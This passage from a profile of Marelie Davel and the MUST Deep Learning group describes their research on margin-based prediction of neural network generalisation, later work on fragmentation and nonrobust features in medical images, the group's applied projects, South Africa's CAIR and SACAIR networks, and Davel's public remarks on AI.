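Davel and Theunissen presented the paper as both a talk and a poster at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which accepted about 20 per cent of submissions that year and chose 6 per cent for a talk. Theunissen joined the group in 2018, completed his doctorate under Barnard in 2021 and became a senior lecturer there in 2025. He also wrote papers with Davel and Barnard in 2019 and 2020 on how networks fit noise, a subject that came up again in their work with Mouton.

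### Margins as predictors

Mouton studied margins. A sample's margin is its distance from a network's decision boundary, the set of inputs for which the network scores two classes equally. An image with a large margin can change considerably before the network classifies it differently, so it seems reasonable to expect networks with large margins to do well on new images. Theorists understand this relation well for some older kinds of classifier.

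Researchers had meanwhile become more cautious about such expectations. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 proposed predictors on over 10,000 networks and found surprising failures. Several of these researchers then helped to organise a 2020 competition, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning. Entrants received trained networks and their training data, but no test images, and had to rank the networks by how well they generalised. All 550 networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so training error did not help to rank them.

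An average margin can mislead even in a controlled experiment. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, trained networks on digits and photographs after giving some images the wrong label and corrupting others with random noise. Both kinds of sample had small margins. A wrongly labelled 7 lies close to correctly labelled 7s, so the boundary has to pass between them, which shrinks the margins of the clean images too. A noise image lies far from all the other samples. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, his doctoral thesis under Davel and Theunissen, suggests that training does not reward enlarging a noise image's margin once the network has memorised the image. Only the small margins caused by wrong labels are a sign of poor generalisation, but an average includes both kinds.

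The direction in which the distance to the decision boundary is measured also matters. The border pixels of an MNIST digit are black in every training image. A network may be so sensitive to them that a faint grey border changes its answer, but no real digit will have such a border, so the nearest point on the decision boundary is then irrelevant to performance. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, therefore searched for the boundary only in directions in which the training images vary a lot. They found these directions by principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much of the variation in the data they account for, and kept between three and eight of them.

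For an image *x* with correct class *i* and rival class *j*, a first estimate of this constrained margin is

*d*(*x*) = (*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) − *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*)) / ‖(∇*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) − ∇*f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*)) **P**<sup>T</sup>‖

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the competing class's score. The gradients ∇*f* show how fast each score changes as the image changes, and the matrix **P** keeps only the part of the gradients in the chosen directions. Without **P**, the formula estimates the ordinary margin.

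Suppose the lead is 26 and shrinks by 5 per unit of movement in a direction that matters and by 12 per unit in one that doesn't. The ordinary margin is 26/√(5² + 12²) = 2, and the shortest route runs mostly in the irrelevant direction. The constrained margin, which allows movement only in the direction that matters, is 26/5 = 5.2. Real boundaries curve, so the program takes a small step, recalculates and repeats until the distance settles. The network's score is the mean over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images and takes one or two minutes to compute.

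They compared the resulting rankings with the true ones using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The competition had eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no task 3. The last column of the table uses margins they measured at the network's first hidden layer.

| Task and images | Constrained margin | Ordinary input margin | Margin at first hidden layer |
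|---|---|---|---|
| 1: photographs (CIFAR10) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 2: house numbers | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 4: photographs (CINIC10) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 5: photographs (CINIC10) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 6: flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| 7: pets | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 8: clothing | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| 9: photographs (CIFAR10, augmented) | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

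An average of 0.66 means the constrained margin put about 83 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 62 per cent for the ordinary margin. The researchers had developed the method on tasks 1 to 5 only, so tuning doesn't explain the good results on the flowers and on task 9. On the competition's own measure, their average for the last four tasks was 27.0, against 22.9 for the winning entry and 23.6 for the best later method they compared. They left out one strong rival method, which generates an artificial test set and checks the network's accuracy on it. That method predicts well, but it doesn't connect generalisation to any property of the network.

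Tasks 4 and 5 used the same images and almost the same networks. The main difference was that only the networks in task 4 used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. The correlation fell from 0.67 in task 4 to 0.23 in task 5, and Mouton could not explain the drop. Depth was also a problem in task 1, where networks with two and six convolutional layers each followed their own relation between margin and accuracy, so the same margin could correspond to different accuracies. On tasks 7 and 8 the networks differed little in accuracy, which makes them hard to rank.

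The method also assumes that directions of high variation are the useful ones. Mouton constructed a case where this is false, with two classes that differ slightly in one feature and vary widely in all the others. Natural images are not usually like this. His experiments covered only small images and networks of modest depth, but he found no network that combined a large constrained margin with poor generalisation. A large margin may therefore always help, even where it does not fully determine performance.

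### Later work, to 2026

Mouton presented the margin paper at the AAAI conference in Vancouver in 2024. He, Davel, Theunissen, Randle Rabe and two others proposed another predictor in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024). Fragmentation describes how broken up the regions are that a network assigns to its classes. As networks grew, it closely followed test error, even where the error rises before falling again, and it helped to predict generalisation. The researchers did not know what causes fragmentation, but they suspected a link with the smoothness of the function the network learns.

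Other researchers have become more sceptical of such measures, and *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile. That criticism is worth taking seriously because the constrained margin depends on depth and performs poorly without batch normalisation. The constrained margin is still a useful result on a particular benchmark, but engineers could not safely use it to choose between networks of different designs.

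Younger members of the group have continued to explore the idea of cooperating classifiers. In *Investigating the relationship between diversity and generalization in deep neural networks*, Van der Spoel and Rabe (2026) treated a single network as an ensemble, a set of predictors whose outputs are combined, and used standard measures of diversity, or how much the predictors differ. Deeper layers were generally more diverse, and more diverse layers were more accurate. Strengthening dropout, which disables random units during training, generally increased diversity, and accuracy tended to rise with it. Van der Spoel, then a master's student, presented the paper, which Davel did not co-author, at the Northern Lights Deep Learning Conference in Tromsø in January 2026.

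Such a correlation does not mean that engineers should increase diversity for its own sake. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, a study of nearly 600 ensembles, trading members' accuracy for diversity helped ensembles of small networks but harmed those of large ones. Those ensembles consisted of separate networks, so the result doesn't contradict van der Spoel and Rabe, but it makes it less likely that their correlation is causal.

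Why neural networks generalise is still an open question, and theorists continue to propose general answers, as in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026). *Deep lifts* (2026) argues that networks can generalise even with "the dumbest optimizer". If such a crude training method is enough, the details of gradient descent cannot fully explain generalisation. The 2020 analysis would then describe how ordinary training organises a network, but part of the reason networks generalise would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the architecture or the data.

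Mouton's most recent work returns to the directions that the constrained margin leaves out. His thesis examined adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. The alterations lay almost entirely outside the directions of greatest variation. In the 2023 paper, he, Theunissen and Davel had assumed that such nearby decision boundaries lie in directions of little use for classifying new images.

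In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether patterns this delicate can still be useful. Most of the authors, including Mouton, work at Kiel University in Germany, and Mouton and Rabe also list North-West University as an affiliation. Davel is not an author of this paper either, but North-West University includes Mouton's talk on it at a biomedical imaging conference in London in the group's news.

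The experiment used five sets of medical images. The researchers trained a network on each set, then altered every training image it had classified correctly, by at most 4/255 of the pixel range, until the network assigned it to a randomly chosen wrong class. They gave the image that wrong class as its new label. To a specialist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with random labels, and only the imperceptible patterns matched the labels. A second network, trained on this set alone, still classified 59 per cent of unaltered tissue images correctly, where guessing would give 11 per cent. On chest X-rays for pneumonia it reached 82 per cent, against 50 for guessing. (These figures give every class equal weight.)

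The imperceptible patterns therefore carry real information about the classes, which complicates the reasoning behind the constrained margin, but they are also unreliable. When the team trained networks to ignore them, accuracy fell from 89 to 76 per cent on the tissue images but rose from 25 to 46 per cent on versions of those images with blur, noise and similar defects. For retinal scans, accuracy fell from 83 to 73 per cent on the originals and rose from 28 to 61 per cent on the degraded versions. There was no such gain on the degraded pneumonia images.

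Mouton and colleagues concluded that the fragile patterns improve accuracy when a hospital's images closely resemble the training data, but that a network that ignores them is safer when scanners or image quality may differ. They tested this with artificial defects, one type of network and images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and have not yet repeated the test with images from independent sources.

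## Directing MUST, work in national networks and public statements on AI

Mouton and Rabe were two of the four postdoctoral fellows at MUST Deep Learning in mid-2026. The group also listed eight staff and associates (two of them administrators), five doctoral students and 13 master's students. A few of these students, including van der Spoel, completed their degrees that year, so slightly fewer were still studying. Eleven of the 18 students were working on theory, mostly generalisation, and six on applications. The other was working on ways to display explanations of models for time series (measurements ordered in time).

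The main student laboratory is in the Faculty of Engineering in Potchefstroom, but some students work from other campuses or companies. Davel, Theunissen and several others work from Hermanus, where MUST Deep Learning has a research office for members and visiting scientists who need to concentrate. The whole group meets every week, and students see their supervisors in smaller groups at least every second week, according to MUST Deep Learning's *Postgraduate Studies in Computer & Electronic Engineering*. Senior students help the new ones, and everyone shares jobs such as writing software.

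For the 2027 intake, the group offered scholarships of R185,000 a year for a master's degree and R205,000 for a doctorate. One project advertised in North-West University's *Shape the Future of Artificial Intelligence* addresses the limited range of networks in the earlier margin research. The student will train many larger networks of several modern designs and test which complexity measures still predict performance on new data. Another treats training as a competition among a network's units to become more important to the result.

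### Applications with outside partners

MUST takes on an application only with a partner from the relevant field, who contributes knowledge of the problem while the group adapts the neural networks. Davel told North-West University in 2022 that these partnerships had led to work on call-centre speech, traffic prediction, art authentication and aircraft wing design. Her staff profile there lists a specific interest in "under-resourced deep learning", by which she means limited data and small models that respond quickly. Her speech research had dealt with limited data from the beginning.

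MUST and Beyond Limits, another research group at the university, are developing a prosthetic hand that needs a small, fast model. The user wears an arm bracelet with sensors that measure the electrical activity of the muscles through the skin (surface electromyography). A network must infer the intended hand movement from these signals. MUST Deep Learning estimates the position of each joint as a number so that the hand can also make the movements between gestures, whereas many similar systems choose from a fixed list of gestures, such as a fist or a pinch.

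The first models were long short-term memory networks, which process a signal step by step and retain information from earlier steps. Their inputs are the signal over time and its strength at different frequencies. Both require little computation, which helps the model run in real time, and a hand that lags behind its wearer is uncomfortable to use. The university describes the estimates of finger angles as highly accurate. The group is now adding grip strength, connecting the models to the prototype's microcontroller, and trying a larger model that it can adjust to each wearer.

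A related study of walking shows how generalisation affects such devices. Engineers would like to tune an artificial leg while its user walks, according to how much energy each step takes. The standard measurement lags by about three minutes, so the group trained models to predict the energy from wearable sensors. The data came from people who walked both freely and with a locked knee brace. Models trained on braced walking also worked well on free walking, but those trained on free walking did poorly on braced walking. This is a serious problem for prosthetics, because most available data come from people without an impairment. One of the 2027 projects aims to address this.

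Mohohlo Tsoeu of the Durban University of Technology supervises the group's sign language translation project, which the signal-distribution company Sentech sponsors. Few recordings of signing come with translations, so the researchers first train a network on a large collection with few or no labels, then teach it to translate using the smaller labelled set. Like Davel's early dictionary work, this approach aims to reduce the amount of expert labelling. North-West University's publication list for the group has no papers on the prosthetic hand or sign language for 2019 to 2026, so neither project can be judged on published results.

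The group has published other work on spoken and written language. Davel worked with Simon Ramalepe and Thipe Modipa of the University of Limpopo to train text generators for Sepedi and for the mixture of Sepedi and English that many speakers use.

### The Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research

Davel also leads North-West University's part of the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR), a national network. CAIR began in November 2011 as a joint centre of the University of KwaZulu-Natal and the CSIR's Meraka Institute, where Davel used to work. Its founders were Tommie Meyer, who headed a research group at the CSIR and became CAIR's director, and Deshen Moodley, a senior lecturer at the University of KwaZulu-Natal who became deputy director.

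Meyer's field was knowledge representation, in which researchers write down facts and rules in a form a computer can draw conclusions from. Neural networks instead find patterns in examples, and Meyer hoped to combine the two approaches. In the CSIR's announcement of the launch, he gave the example of a program that recognises objects in video and passes them as facts to a reasoning system that helps manage a disaster.

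In 2015 CAIR expanded to four more universities: Cape Town, Pretoria, Stellenbosch and North-West. The CSIR began coordinating the network, and the Department of Science and Technology provided most of the money, according to the University of Pretoria. Each university has one or more nodes, which are research groups with their own staff and subjects. Davel's node covers deep learning. By 2020 the network had nine groups at six universities, including a second deep learning group in KwaZulu-Natal and a group in Pretoria on the ethics of AI (Gerber, 2020, in *Proceedings of the First Southern African Conference for Artificial Intelligence Research*).

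### From a meeting in Hermanus to a national conference

In 2018 it was North-West University's turn to host CAIR's yearly meeting for its members. Davel and Barnard put together the programme, which ran in Hermanus from 7 to 9 November and had deep learning as its theme. About 40 people attended introductory tutorials, presented unfinished research and debated scientific, social and philosophical questions. The talks ranged from the theory of neural networks to space physics and the ethics of social robots and autonomous weapons, according to North-West University's *NWU hosts CAIR FAIR 2018* (2018).

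The node representatives liked the meeting enough to look into holding an accredited version the following year. South Africa's Department of Higher Education and Training subsidises universities for research publications that meet its peer-review rules, but talks at an informal meeting do not qualify. The call for papers for FAIR 2019, the first Forum for Artificial Intelligence Research, therefore separated full papers, which reviewers would assess to the department's standard, from extended abstracts, which would get a light review and would not qualify for the subsidy.

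Davel and Barnard edited the *Proceedings of the South African Forum for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020). The forum took place in Cape Town in December 2019 and attracted 72 submissions of all kinds. At least two reviewers read each full paper without knowing who had written it, and the organisers accepted 20.

Davel then edited a special issue of the *South African Computer Journal* with Moodley. They invited versions of selected papers extended by at least 30 per cent and sent each to at least three reviewers. Nine papers passed review. In their *Guest Editorial*, Moodley and Davel (2020) wrote that the forum was meant to give South African researchers from many disciplines a place to meet and publish. There were active groups in departments of philosophy, statistics and engineering as well as computer science.

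Four of the nine papers had one or other of the two editors as an author. The field was small, and the pattern continued in 2020, when the forum became the Southern African Conference for Artificial Intelligence Research (SACAIR). Davel was one of two chairs for machine learning theory. Reviewers accepted seven of the eight papers in that track, and she co-wrote at least four. The reviewing was double-blind, which gives some protection against favouritism. But a national conference that gets half of its theory papers from one group has few other theorists to draw on, and acceptance there is weak evidence of how the group's work compares internationally. The group's papers at the AAAI conference are better evidence.

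SACAIR's *AI at the Edge* announced the sixth conference for December 2025, with separate tracks for learning from data, symbolic reasoning, and responsible and ethical AI. The organisers scheduled the seventh for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in KwaZulu-Natal. Davel's students and colleagues have published at the conference nearly every year.

### The research chair and the programme with Stefan Lotz

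In 2020 North-West University said Davel's work as a research professor consisted of independent research, supervising postgraduates, and consulting for government and industry. She is also a rated researcher of South Africa's National Research Foundation, the state agency that funds much of the country's academic research. The foundation rates researchers in several categories, after specialists in their field review the quality of their recent work. The university does not say which category she is in.

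From 2025 to 2030 Davel holds a national chair in Deep Learning under the South African Research Chairs Initiative (SARChI). The government and the National Research Foundation run the scheme to expand the country's scientific research in support of national development, according to Engineering News' *UP awarded four SARChI chairs*. Chairholders mainly do research and train postgraduates. Meyer also received a SARChI chair in 2025, in symbolic AI, and Moodley already held a research chair in AI systems, according to the University of Cape Town's *SARChI chair awarded to Prof Tommie Meyer* (2025). Both of CAIR's founders had moved to Cape Town by then.

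Davel's other national role is at the National Institute for Theoretical and Computational Sciences (NITheCS), a network that supports theoretical research across South African universities. She and Stefan Lotz, a physicist at the South African National Space Agency, lead its machine learning programme. NITheCS's *Machine Learning in support of Computational and Theoretical Sciences* describes the programme's aims as developing new machine learning techniques and helping scientists in other fields use existing ones. The programme held its first workshop online in March 2022. Its members include Moodley and researchers from Stellenbosch, Limpopo and KwaZulu-Natal.

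Lotz and Davel had worked together since at least 2019. Lotz studies space weather, the disturbances that the solar wind (a stream of charged particles from the Sun) causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Strong disturbances can drive unwanted currents through power lines. A neural network can predict the disturbances from solar wind measurements, but an ordinary network gives a physicist little idea of which measurements affected its prediction.

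With their student Jacques Beukes, they designed a network that is easier to interpret and used it to rank the measurements by importance. The ranking agreed with what physicists already knew. This was a sensible first test, because a method that gets a well-understood process wrong can't be trusted on others, but agreement in one case does not guarantee that the method will be right elsewhere.

The NITheCS programme extends this idea to other time series, such as weather, financial and speech data. In 2025 Theunissen, Rabe and Davel described KnowIt, a software toolkit for building models of time series and interpreting their predictions. In May 2026 Theunissen, Rabe and Mouton also taught the basics of neural networks in three online lectures, which NITheCS advertised as a compressed introduction (*Fundamentals of Artificial Neural Networks*, 2026).

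### Public statements

Davel's fullest public comments on AI come from an interview that North-West University published on its own website and paid to place in Daily Maverick on 30 August 2022. The writer compares deep learning with magic, but Davel's own remarks are more restrained. She said that neural networks are widely used but that researchers still cannot fully explain "how they work and when they fail". Her group was studying how these networks behave in situations that their training did not cover.

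She also gave two reasons to study how networks reach their decisions. One is to check whether their steps are "indeed fair and unbiased". The other is to learn things that a network may have found and people do not know, such as a new way to diagnose a disease. Her own research has mostly followed the second reason. The theses that her group lists under interpretability deal with time series and the influence of training samples, and none has fairness or bias in its title. She did not say what should happen when a network turns out to be unfair, or who should check.

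Davel was enthusiastic about applications of AI. She said a "digital revolution" was sweeping across every industry, and that her team had repeatedly found it could build a useful tool where the data existed, even when a partner's idea initially sounded far-fetched. Her 2020 editorial with Moodley has a similar tone. It mentions that the power utility Eskom was exploring machine learning to predict faults at its power stations, and that the revenue service was building systems to detect irregular tax returns. Davel and Moodley presented both as signs of AI's potential in South Africa and did not discuss their risks.

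In June 2022 Davel spoke about her career at a Stellenbosch University lunch for women in the mathematical sciences. She had wanted to understand the "nature of the universe" and began a physics degree at Stellenbosch in the early 1990s on a CSIR bursary. She switched partway through, at someone else's request, to computer science, which was newly in demand, and finished top of her class. Fourie-Basson (2022) reports in *Why it is important to talk about women in the mathematical sciences* that Davel became the first female full professor in North-West University's engineering faculty when she joined it in 2018.

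Davel does not appear to have spoken or written publicly about AI safety, regulation or South African AI policy. She helped to choose the programme for the 2018 debates in Hermanus, but the university's account does not record what she said there about autonomous weapons or anything else. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, the philosopher who leads CAIR's ethics group, issued the call for papers for SACAIR 2026, whose theme was "Power, Justice, and the Governance of AI". The call, *2nd CFP Southern African Conference for AI Research SACAIR 2026* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2026), does not mention Davel.
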